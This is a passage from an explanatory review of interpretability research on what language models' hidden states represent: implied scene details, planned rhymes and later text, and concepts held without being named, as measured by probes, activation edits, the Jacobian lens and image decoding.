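A model can also give correct answers when its picture of the situation is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that a model gave valid taxi directions although the street map its directions implied was inconsistent. A model could learn which turns usually follow which on common trips without learning a single street layout consistent with all of them. Testing additional ordinary trips would not reveal the problem, just as ordinary box texts don't reveal that the model removes objects everywhere at once.

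An inconsistent map may still represent part of a place. Most of Arslan and Kominsky's readers missed the two suns, but that doesn't mean they imagined nothing. The taxi result is much stronger evidence against a complete, connected representation than against representations of local facts, such as which street comes after a given corner.

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, argue more broadly that standard language models rely on which words occur together and therefore fail to form globally consistent representations of people, things and events. Much of their case rests on earlier findings, including the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The reversal curse concerns facts learned in training, so it doesn't show what happens to a fact in the text that the model is reading.

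In Borazjanizadeh and McClelland's own experiment, the text does contain the fact the model needs. The model is given "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is" and should continue with "Michael". Small GPT-2 models that they trained on 12 to 50 million tokens gave "John" a higher probability, and so did the original GPT-2. They also built a model that stores each sentence as a single vector and refers back to those vectors. With more training data, this model went from rating the wrong name roughly 12 times as likely as the right one to rating it 3 times as likely (a drop from about 2.5 to 1.1 in log probability difference). Yet Mistral 7B, a standard model with far more training, got the right answer. The experiment is therefore evidence of a weakness in small models with little training, but doesn't show that all standard models share it.

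Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on different pointers depending on whether the answer comes before or after the word used in the question when both appear in the text. A large model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" and "Who loves tea?" correctly without storing one fact that serves both questions, so correct answers in both directions don't prove that a single consistent representation produced them.

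### What to expect for the ball and the mug

| Detail | Example | What the hidden states probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and unchanged | The key is in the drawer | A link between "key" and "drawer", less reliable in the middle of a long list |
| Stated, then changed | The mug is in the drawer, not on the shelf | Traces at the sentences that describe the change, which the model combines when it needs the answer |
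| Implied, never mentioned | The shelf is empty, if it held only the mug | Possibly this fact, mainly if the following words depend on it |
| Several facts combined | Whether the clerk can see the ball from the drawer | Perhaps the separate facts, but not necessarily a layout that connects them |
| Unspecified | The ball's colour | Nothing that these experiments could detect |

The experiments provide little evidence about the ball's colour because they all needed a correct answer to compare with the probe's, which the researchers worked out from the text or the rules of the game. There is no such answer for the colour, so a probe that reported "red" before the model had written it would be neither right nor wrong until the description was finished.

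TextWorld comes closest to an exception, because some of its facts were undetermined and the correct label for them was "unknown". For example, this was the correct label for a door's key if the player had never tried it. But the published scores combine all three labels, so they don't show how well the hidden states separate undetermined facts from false ones. Even a perfect score would mean only that the model represents the question as open, much like a person who leaves the ball's colour out of a mental image.

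One experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues bears on details missing from the text. They copied a pointer to the word "cod" into a run whose text never mentioned cod, and the model didn't answer "cod". When they copied the hidden state from one layer later, after the lookup, the model did answer "cod". The model could therefore name a food that wasn't in the text, and the pointer had failed because there was no word for it to lead to. A pointer also couldn't supply the colour of a ball if the text never states it. If the hidden states contain that colour before the model writes it, they must hold it in a form other than a pointer to a word in the text.

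## How far ahead models represent the text they will write

If the hidden states encode the ball's colour before the text mentions it, they may encode it as a word the model is likely to write. Anticipation, which researchers usually call planning, means that hidden states carry information about text several tokens or even paragraphs ahead, and perhaps help produce it.

Suppose a probe reads the hidden states at the end of the request about the ball and correctly predicts that the answer will contain the word "floor". Like a probe for the ball's colour, it may have learned to predict the word from the request alone, since balls that leave tables usually land on floors. The model may instead have computed where the ball will land, but it may not use this result when it writes. If it does, replacing "floor" with "sofa" in the hidden state should make the ball in the answer land on a sofa,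 and the model may mention the sofa a sentence before the ball lands.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that only causal evidence should count as evidence of planning. In their example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a probe could predict many of its later numbers, but counting in twos requires no plan. They use "forward planning" for a hidden state that causes the model to write a particular later word, and "backward planning" for a hidden state that also causes it to write the words leading up to that word.

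If a representation of "orange" in the hidden states makes the model more likely to write "an" and then "orange", the model has planned backward from "orange" to "an". When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin and cause the model to name it. But this isn't backward planning, because the model would have written "is" even without that representation.

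### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Couplets are a convenient test because the first line restricts how the second can end. A model could choose the last word at the line break and build the line around it, or write most of the line and then choose a last word that rhymes and fits. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call these strategies planning and improvisation, and compare them on a couplet that Anthropic researchers had used in 2025 to study the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

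The Anthropic researchers broke the hidden states down into features, which are patterns that each tend to become active for one concept, such as a word or a sound. They found roughly this sequence:

1. At the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "grab it" become active.
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line has any words.
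3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more likely in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raise the score of "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the new line ended with "a powerful habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One poem began with moonlight and originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they inserted "green", the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

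This is strong evidence that the hidden states at the line break can cause later text, because merely damaging them would be unlikely to produce a sensible line that leads up to "green". But "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", the last word of that poem's first line, so the inserted features overrode the rhyme and were probably stronger than any Claude would have produced by itself. In unedited runs, the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features.

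The hidden states at the line break are the same in every run with this first line, so "rabbit" and "habit" are defaults rather than choices made in a particular run. Sampling could still determine which one the model uses as it writes the next line.

A rhyming couplet doesn't prove that a model planned the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They then searched for features that represented a later word and also influenced the words leading up to it. A feature qualified only if suppressing it early changed the next token and at least one token after that, and removed the later word altogether. No features in this couplet qualified. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about the sound of "grab it" seem to have combined with cues about compulsion from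 "had to". Both models produced a rhyme that makes sense, so a reader couldn't tell from the couplets which model had planned its ending.

### Rhyme information that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how common this kind of planning is in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model completed 1,200 couplets. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 of them to predict the last word of the second line, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

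In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a predictor based only on word frequency. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better. They also beat probes at the first word of the second line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models had a clear advantage.

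To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui paired first lines that ended in different sounds, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The results below are for copying all layers at once, with 100 samples per case.

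| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, copying the hidden state at the line break changed the rhyme in at most 7% of samples. So in 13 of the 14 models, that hidden state had almost no effect on the rhyme, even where a probe could predict the rhyme from it.

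In Gemma-3-27B, unlike in the other models, the rhyme depended on the hidden state at the last word up to about layer 30, and on the hidden state at the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. When they changed only the information these heads copied, 57% of lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole hidden state at the best single layer. They used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be due to sampling error.

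The other 13 models may attend to "fright" only when they generate the rhyme, as the text-and-defaults view predicts. They could also store a planned ending at the position of "fright". Copying the hidden state at that position replaces both the word's representation and anything else stored there, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the intervention shows only that the line break carries information about the rhyme sound, since any word that rhymed with "fear" counted as a success.

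Results from other models suggest that size isn't the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B active on words that rhyme with "night". The feature also tends to be active at the line break after a couplet's first line, but not after the second, where the model doesn't need another rhyme. Changing Gemma's hidden states at either the last word or the line break can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break.

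### Code, paths and yes-or-no answers

Planning can also vary from task to task within one model. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming problems that it could solve. They classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one problem, the model had to sort a list by the second value in each entry, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for the digit 1 was active just before the model wrote a comma, several tokens before it wrote the 1. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified which value to sort by.

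The feature clearly affected the code, but it may represent the instruction to use the second value rather than a plan to write "1" later. Nainani and colleagues also note that some features passed their tests even though only one of the ten words they promoted was relevant to the task, so the 13 planned solutions may include some false positives.

A version of Gemma-2-2B not trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. When the minus-sign features were suppressed, it produced the right formula. So a model can represent two incompatible continuations and produce the wrong one.

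Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how quickly anticipation fades with distance. They trained small GPT-style models, compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes, and calculated the mutual information between codes from the prompt and codes from later positions:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

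The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the hidden states held about a fifth as much information about the choice of a token ten places further on as about the next token. In a path-finding task, the information extended much further ahead. The prompt listed the connections in a network, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For short routes, the hidden states held more information about the second stop than about the first, perhaps because the model worked backwards from the goal.

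Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. In short networks, where the model solved 92% of problems, the hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unwritten correct route as with the decoy. In longer networks, where the model solved 60%, the ratio was 1.45. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

A model can therefore represent a continuation that it never writes. Sion found almost no sign of this when testing for a rejected route in Gemma 4 31B, but that model was much larger and trained on ordinary text, and the method was different. The prompts used by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also contained all the connections, so the text implied the unused route, unlike the ball's colour. The researchers didn't change any hidden states, so their results don't show that the model used the information.

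The same limit applies to the yes-or-no tasks in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, which asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before giving its verdict. At each token, the researchers calculated how strongly it favoured one answer:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

An answer counted as settled once $\delta$ favoured it by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and never favoured the other answer afterwards. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, depending on the task. In the standard version, the answer settled at about token 26 and appeared at about token 43.

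The numbers in the prompt determined the correct answer, so the model was working out an implied detail. Because the software always took the most likely token, the model would have written the same answer in every run. The result shows that a preference can settle well before the model expresses it, but it isn't evidence that the model can choose one of several equally good answers in advance. Pushing the hidden states towards the other answer moved $\delta$ slightly but didn't reliably change the final answer.

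### The topic of the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a whole paragraph before Llama 3.2 3B wrote it. They saved the model's hidden states at the break between two paragraphs and turned them into text in two ways. First, they inserted the states into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and used it to generate text. Second, they used a linear map to convert the states into a vector that a separate program, SONAR, can decode into text.

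The researchers compared the results with the paragraph the model actually wrote. They also had the model write the paragraph again from the full preceding text, a form of branching.

| Source of the comparison text | Overall similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, inserted into a blank copy | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Hidden states, converted for SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
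| Full preceding text, written again | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A blank copy with no information about the paragraph scored 0.20 for similarity and found a related subject 4% of the time. When given the paragraph's first five tokens, it scored 0.50. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry about as much information as seeing the next 5 to 10 tokens.

The decoders recovered the subject much better than the details. SONAR often produced a paragraph in the right field but hardly ever got specific facts right. The other method got them right more often, though its blank copy is a language model and could have supplied some of those facts itself.

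Much of the subject was also predictable from the context, because the prompts typically gave the document's title and listed the topics it should cover. Paragraphs rewritten from the full text matched the originals far better than either decoder's output did, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden states held information a good reader couldn't have inferred from the text. It also doesn't show that the model used the decoded information.

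The text up to the break determined the subject of the rewritten paragraphs more firmly than their details. Nearly all of them had the right subject, but about a fifth didn't share even moderately specific details with the original. The temperature was only 0.3, and the details would probably vary more at an ordinary setting.

The researchers could decode less about text further ahead. They tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of outlines shared even basic details with the real one. In another test, they used 20 pairs of topics and decoded hidden states from Gemma-2-9B just before, at and just after a paragraph break. Similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have prepared for the new paragraph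 mostly at the break.

### One topic against fifteen details

Suppose a model answers the request about the ball with this paragraph: "A tall woman in a grey raincoat hurries in through a glass door and catches the walnut table with her hip. A red rubber ball rolls off, bounces twice on the stone floor and stops against a brass umbrella stand." In 40 words, it adds about 15 details that the request left open, including the woman's height, the colour of her raincoat, the two bounces and where the ball stops.

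If each detail had four equally likely values, the number of possible scenes would be

$$4^{15} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

The figures are invented, and real details are less independent. For example, an umbrella stand is more likely if someone in the scene is wearing a raincoat. A hidden state that encoded only the topic, a woman who knocks a ball off a table, would rule out almost none of these scenes. If the model had also planned the last word, "stand", that would fix one more detail but still leave hundreds of millions of possible scenes.

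| Study | What the hidden states held in advance | Whether changing it changed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's couplets | Two candidate words | Yes |
| Ma and Rui | One rhyme | Clearly at the line break in only one of 14 models |
| Nainani and colleagues | One later token at a time | Yes, in 13 of 60 programming problems |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Stops on routes implied by the prompt | Not tested |
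| *When Does a Language Model Commit?* | One yes-or-no answer | Not reliably |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | One subject and a few details | Not established |

In Pochinkov and colleagues' study, the hidden states matched a look-ahead of 5 to 10 tokens in overall similarity, which depends heavily on the subject, but they didn't reveal the actual words. The first ten words of the example, "A tall woman in a grey raincoat hurries in through", contain 5 of the 15 details, and the study doesn't show that a model represents those details before writing them.

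To represent a scene, a model must also assign the details to the right objects. A model could have features for "red", "brass" and "walnut" active at the start of a paragraph without having assigned red to the ball, brass to the stand and walnut to the table. None of these studies tested whether models make such assignments for text they have yet to write. They also used poems, code, puzzles and informational prose rather than imagined scenes, so they don't rule out that a model represents more of a scene than the researchers looked for.

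### Whether larger models plan further ahead

Most of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may plan more. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", depending on the job they would name next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of cases that required it.

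The hidden states contained features for the job itself, such as "accountant". Suppressing these features made the models less accurate when the right article was "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many errors. Strengthening them worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often chose the wrong article without it. These smaller models seem to have had part of the mechanism, but it was too weak to work reliably.

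Couplets showed less planning. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and when the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, it produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The rest of the line changed too. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the changed lines and had the model finish them while still pushing it towards that rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it did when finishing lines written for the old one. The hidden states could therefore cause a rhyme without making the earlier words lead up to it.

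The researchers found some signs of backward planning over shorter distances. They strengthened features for particular rhyme words while the models continued simple children's stories. With a feature for "night" strengthened, a model might write "in the night" rather than just insert the word. Larger models adapted the surrounding phrase more often, but the effect depended on how much the researchers strengthened the feature, and such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

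The evidence therefore supports the claim that planning increases with model size, but the increase isn't uniform. Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Design or training presumably matters too.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way a model is trained could affect how well it plans. A model usually learns by predicting the next word of existing text. If it favours "a" where the text has "an accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has written itself, so it has to deal with the results of poor planning. Many current models are trained heavily in this way, so results from older and smaller models may underestimate their ability to plan.

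In Qwen3, forward planning improved before backward planning did. If larger models follow the same pattern, they may get better at choosing a later word in advance well before they get good at shaping the surrounding passage to fit it. A model might choose "red" several sentences before writing it, yet still fail to prepare for a later sentence in which someone mistakes the ball for a tomato.

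## Whether a model can hold an object in mind without naming it

In the poetry experiments, the model went on to write the word it had anticipated, so the hidden states may have contained only an early version of the output. To test whether a model can represent an object it isn't about to mention, researchers tell it to copy a sentence such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while thinking about an unrelated object, like a bicycle. If the copy is exact, its words contain no information about bicycles, so any sign of a bicycle in the hidden states at those words has another source.

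The prompt names the bicycle, so attention can retrieve it from there as the model copies each word. In twenty questions, the model has to choose the secret object itself. This test shows only whether the model retrieves the bicycle when the copying doesn't require it.

Finding a bicycle in the hidden states would mean little without comparisons. The method might detect bicycles everywhere, or the word "bicycle" might affect all later hidden states regardless of the instruction. Researchers therefore keep the copied sentence the same and change the instruction.

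| Instruction | What the comparison helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| None | The copied sentence suggests a bicycle by itself |
| Think about a rose | The method mistakes any instruction to think about something for a bicycle |
| Do not think about a bicycle | The word "bicycle" in the prompt is enough, whatever the instruction |
| A passing mention of a bicycle | The same, without a ban that might itself make the bicycle more prominent |

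The last comparison matters because people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, and models might show something similar.

### Thinking about aquariums

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the copying test on Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "aquariums", Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. The next step was to measure how closely the hidden states $h$ at the copied words pointed in the direction of this concept vector $v$:

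$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Concept vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the hidden states at some of the copied words pointed clearly towards "aquariums" when the model was told to think about aquariums, and less clearly when it was told not to. The strength of this signal varied a lot from word to word, with no obvious pattern. On average, every model had a stronger signal with "think" than with "don't think", and most had some signal even with "don't think". Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling it to.

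The gap between "think" and "don't think" also varied by layer, usually appearing in the second half of the layers and shrinking towards the end. By the last layer, the signal had returned to baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still above baseline in the Claude 3 models. The older models may therefore have been close to writing "aquariums" throughout. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the aquarium seems to have had practically no effect on the output, which is better evidence that a model can hold an object in mind without naming it.

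Lindsey also tried prompts that mention the word without telling the model to think about it, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent, so negation alone doesn't explain the main result. But both versions mention aquariums. If they put aquariums into the hidden states equally strongly, the gap would be zero even if the mention alone had a large effect.

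The baseline of unrelated words has a similar weakness. It shows that the hidden states pointed towards aquariums more than towards other things, but not where they would have pointed without any instruction. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) added that comparison for 25 open-weight models in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They found that all of the models could strengthen a named concept in their hidden states when instructed to, most of all at punctuation marks and words like "the".

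Lindsey calls the models' control over their hidden states highly imperfect and warns that the results may depend on the few prompts used and that a concept vector may carry unintended meanings. Results were weaker on a harder task in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), in which models received feedback on a measurement of their hidden states and had to shift it. When the sentences were fixed, 7 of 10 models showed no control, and the other three moved the measurement by at most 2 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps models do much better in the copying test because the prompt names the object, so attention has a word to retrieve.

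A related experiment tested whether a model can distinguish such an object from the text it is reading. Lindsey added a concept vector to the hidden states at the words of a sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both. So the hidden states at a word can represent an unrelated concept as well as the word itself, and the model can use whichever it needs to answer. Unlike in the copying test, though, the model did not produce the concept itself.

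### A list of words from a hidden state

A concept vector can reveal only an object that the researcher thought to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that searches the whole vocabulary instead. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it works in three steps:

1. Take the hidden state at one position and layer. Work out how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the last layer's hidden states, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
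2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in about 1,000 passages of text. This gives one matrix for each layer.
3. Multiply the hidden state of interest by this matrix, rescale the result, and apply the output matrix that the model normally uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for words.

In symbols, with $\ell$ for the layer, $t$ for the position of the hidden state and $t'$ for the same or a later position, the average is

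$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

and the lens turns a hidden state $h_\ell$ into a ranking of words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling.

Because the lens averages effects across passages, it mainly finds content whose effect is consistent. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the score of "orange" by 0.8 in half of all passages and by 0.6 in the other half. Raising the second by 1 raises the score by 2 in half of the passages and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average effects are 0.7 and 0, so the lens gives the second number no weight, although it has the larger effect in any single passage. A word near the top of the list is therefore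 one that the hidden state tends to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts. If a model encoded an object in a way that mattered only in one unusual context, the lens could miss it.

### Citrus fruits and a crooked painting

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence about the painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. In some layers it also listed words for the act of thinking, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

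The prompt said "citrus fruits", so the model supplied the example "orange" itself. This resembles, on a small scale, filling in a colour for a ball when the request didn't specify one. But "orange" was a default, since the prompt and the copied words were the same in every run. The word alone also doesn't show whether the model represented the fruit or the colour, though "lemon" and "fruit" suggest the fruit.

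In another example, the prompt told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ while it copied the same sentence. The lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, and then "seven". A model can therefore compute an implied detail while its output is about something else.

Over many trials, the target almost never appeared in the lens without an instruction. When the prompt said to think about the target, it appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and generally more often in larger models. When the prompt said the target was irrelevant, it appeared much less often, but still more often than when the prompt didn't mention it.

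Merely naming the target in the prompt put it at the top of the lens's ranking on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the target gave about the same result as mentioning it. So for single objects, much of what looks like deliberate thinking may be an after-effect of the word appearing in the prompt. But a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any copied word in any layer. This lenient criterion could hide a real difference in how strongly or how long the model represented the object, which Lindsey's averages would show better.

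The level is lower when the prompt calls the object irrelevant than when it merely mentions the object. This is probably the best evidence that instructions have an effect of their own. Both prompts name the object, so the word alone can't explain the difference.

### Whether the model uses the unspoken words

The model doesn't need the object in the copying test, since the right output is the same with or without it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the model on problems it can solve only through an unspoken step. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

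They then exchanged "spider" for "ant" in the hidden states. If $V$ contains the lens vectors for the two words and $c$ gives the amount of each in $h$, the edited state is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the state had 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant", it now has 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and everything else stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such problems, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

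The same method changed a planned rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 followed a line ending in "night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the hidden states, the line ended in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

In a stricter test, Gurnee and colleagues made the same exchange across several tasks, replacing "France" with "China" in the hidden states without changing the prompts. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved words that the lens had found only weakly. These prompts named the country, so the result shows how a model uses a stated detail rather than one it filled in.

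In another experiment, which bears more directly on rich descriptions, the researchers asked models to describe what a person feels in a particular moment, such as on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. At each word, they removed the ten most active lens vectors in a range of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The descriptions stayed detailed but became more like logs of events, with much less language about feelings. So a model can apparently write many specific details without the unspoken concepts that were most active in those layers. This fits the idea that many of the details are on-demand details, but it doesn't prove that they had no earlier representation, because later layers may have restored some of what was removed and a vector for the next word was exempt.

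### How much the model can hold

The lens can find fairly little content in a hidden state. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, but several may belong to one idea. To estimate the limit, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked how many the lens found at each comma. When the words were unrelated, it found only about six at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. Earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived.

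The number was far higher with related words, but this was because the model was representing their category, which the lens showed as many individual names. After the model had read a few animals from a list of 80, the lens found nearly all of them, including those the model hadn't read yet. After the single word "shark", the lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

This makes the lens hard to apply to a scene, such as the one in which the woman in the grey raincoat bumps a red ball with her hip and it rolls to an umbrella stand. A list containing "rain", "coat" and "umbrella" might mean that the model represented an umbrella in the scene, or only that raincoats go with umbrellas. The limit of about six unrelated words may not apply to a scene, because its details are related, but one still can't count each word in the list as a detail of the scene.

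The limit also applies to each position separately, so a model could spread its representation of a scene over many words and retrieve parts of it through attention.

The lens is also limited in describing scenes because it has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "umbrella stand" would at best show up as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built extensions for longer words and phrases. One extension trains a second model to describe a hidden state in short phrases. It produced "blackmail him by revealing" for a hidden state where the original lens gave only "black".

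The other limit is that a list doesn't show which words belong together, such as whether "red" goes with the ball or the table. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and think the model may well have structure beyond what the lens can detect. An extension that produces phrases might find "red ball", but it can also supply a plausible pairing that the model doesn't represent.

The hidden states may also contain much more than the lens detects. The part it detects accounts for at most 10% of their variation. The researchers split concept vectors into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part was only 6% to 7% of a typical vector, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The remainder could contain finer details about the object, but if so, the model makes little use of them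 when it reports what it is thinking about.

Instructing a model to imagine something may barely change the part of its representation that the lens doesn't pick up. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python, and compared the result with real Python. Such instructions changed what the lens found but not the rest of the model's representation of the code. The model seems to have added something like a label for the imagined property rather than fully reworking its representation of what it had read.

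### Drawing a hidden state

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the unspoken content is made of words because words are all these models produce. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual counterpart. Several existing models process text and generate images with one connected network, so researchers can take a hidden state produced while the model processes text and send it to the part that generates images.

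Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, did this with a method called the V-Lens. They take the hidden state at one word and insert it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model draws the picture. Hidden states in different layers have different averages and spreads, so they first adjust the state to suit the layer where they insert it:

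$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{Dx}{\lVert Dx \rVert}, \qquad x = h_\ell - \mu_\ell$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average states in the original layer and the new one, $D$ rescales each number to its spread in the new layer, and $s_R$ is the usual distance from the average there. None of this requires training on pictures.

They used the V-Lens in the copying test with two models. They told Show-o2 to think about a bicycle while it copied an unrelated sentence, then drew the hidden state at the word "the" in the copy. They did this three times, starting each drawing from different random noise, and every picture showed a bicycle. When they told the model to think about a rose, or gave it no instruction about what to think of, none of the three pictures showed a bicycle. In the other model, HunyuanImage-3.0, the picture drawn from the full stop at the end of the copy showed a bread roll.

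The rose run was a check for false bicycles and was not an attempt to recover a rose. Together with the run that had no instruction, it makes it very unlikely that the generator draws a bicycle whenever it gets an uninformative state. But the examples come from one word and one layer in each model, so they show that a picture of the held object is possible, not how often one would appear at a word the researchers had picked in advance. The researchers also did not include a run that mentioned a bicycle without an instruction to think about it, and in Claude models a mention alone has a large effect.

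Pictures decoded from a model's hidden states can reveal objects that lists of words miss. Braun and colleagues asked five models questions such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on. At the last word of the description ("animal"), the V-Lens produced a picture of the unnamed object in at least two thirds of the questions for every model. Methods that turn the same hidden states into words, including the Jacobian lens, ranked the object among their top ten words in at most four questions per model. Just before the answer, however, the V-Lens recovered the object in 11 of 15 questions from layer 24 of Show-o2 but in none from layer 27, so a missing picture is poor evidence that the hidden state lacks information about the object.

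### What the generator adds

An image generator that draws a picture from a model's hidden state has to put something in every part of the picture, so it can add details that the hidden state doesn't contain. If the hidden state specifies only a bicycle, the picture will still have a frame colour, a definite number of spokes, a camera angle and a background. These details make the picture look like much stronger evidence of a detailed representation than the word "bicycle". A second language model that puts a hidden state into sentences can also add details, but the problem is worse with pictures because a sentence can leave out a colour more easily.

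Repeating the drawing with different seeds helps separate the two sources, much as branching does for text. The hidden state is the same each time and only the noise changes. If the colour varies from seed to seed, the hidden state probably didn't fix it. If the colour stays the same, either the hidden state or a default in the generator may have fixed it.

How much agreement means depends on that habit. Suppose the generator chooses among four colours with equal probability when nothing specifies one. Three bicycles then have the same colour with probability

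$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

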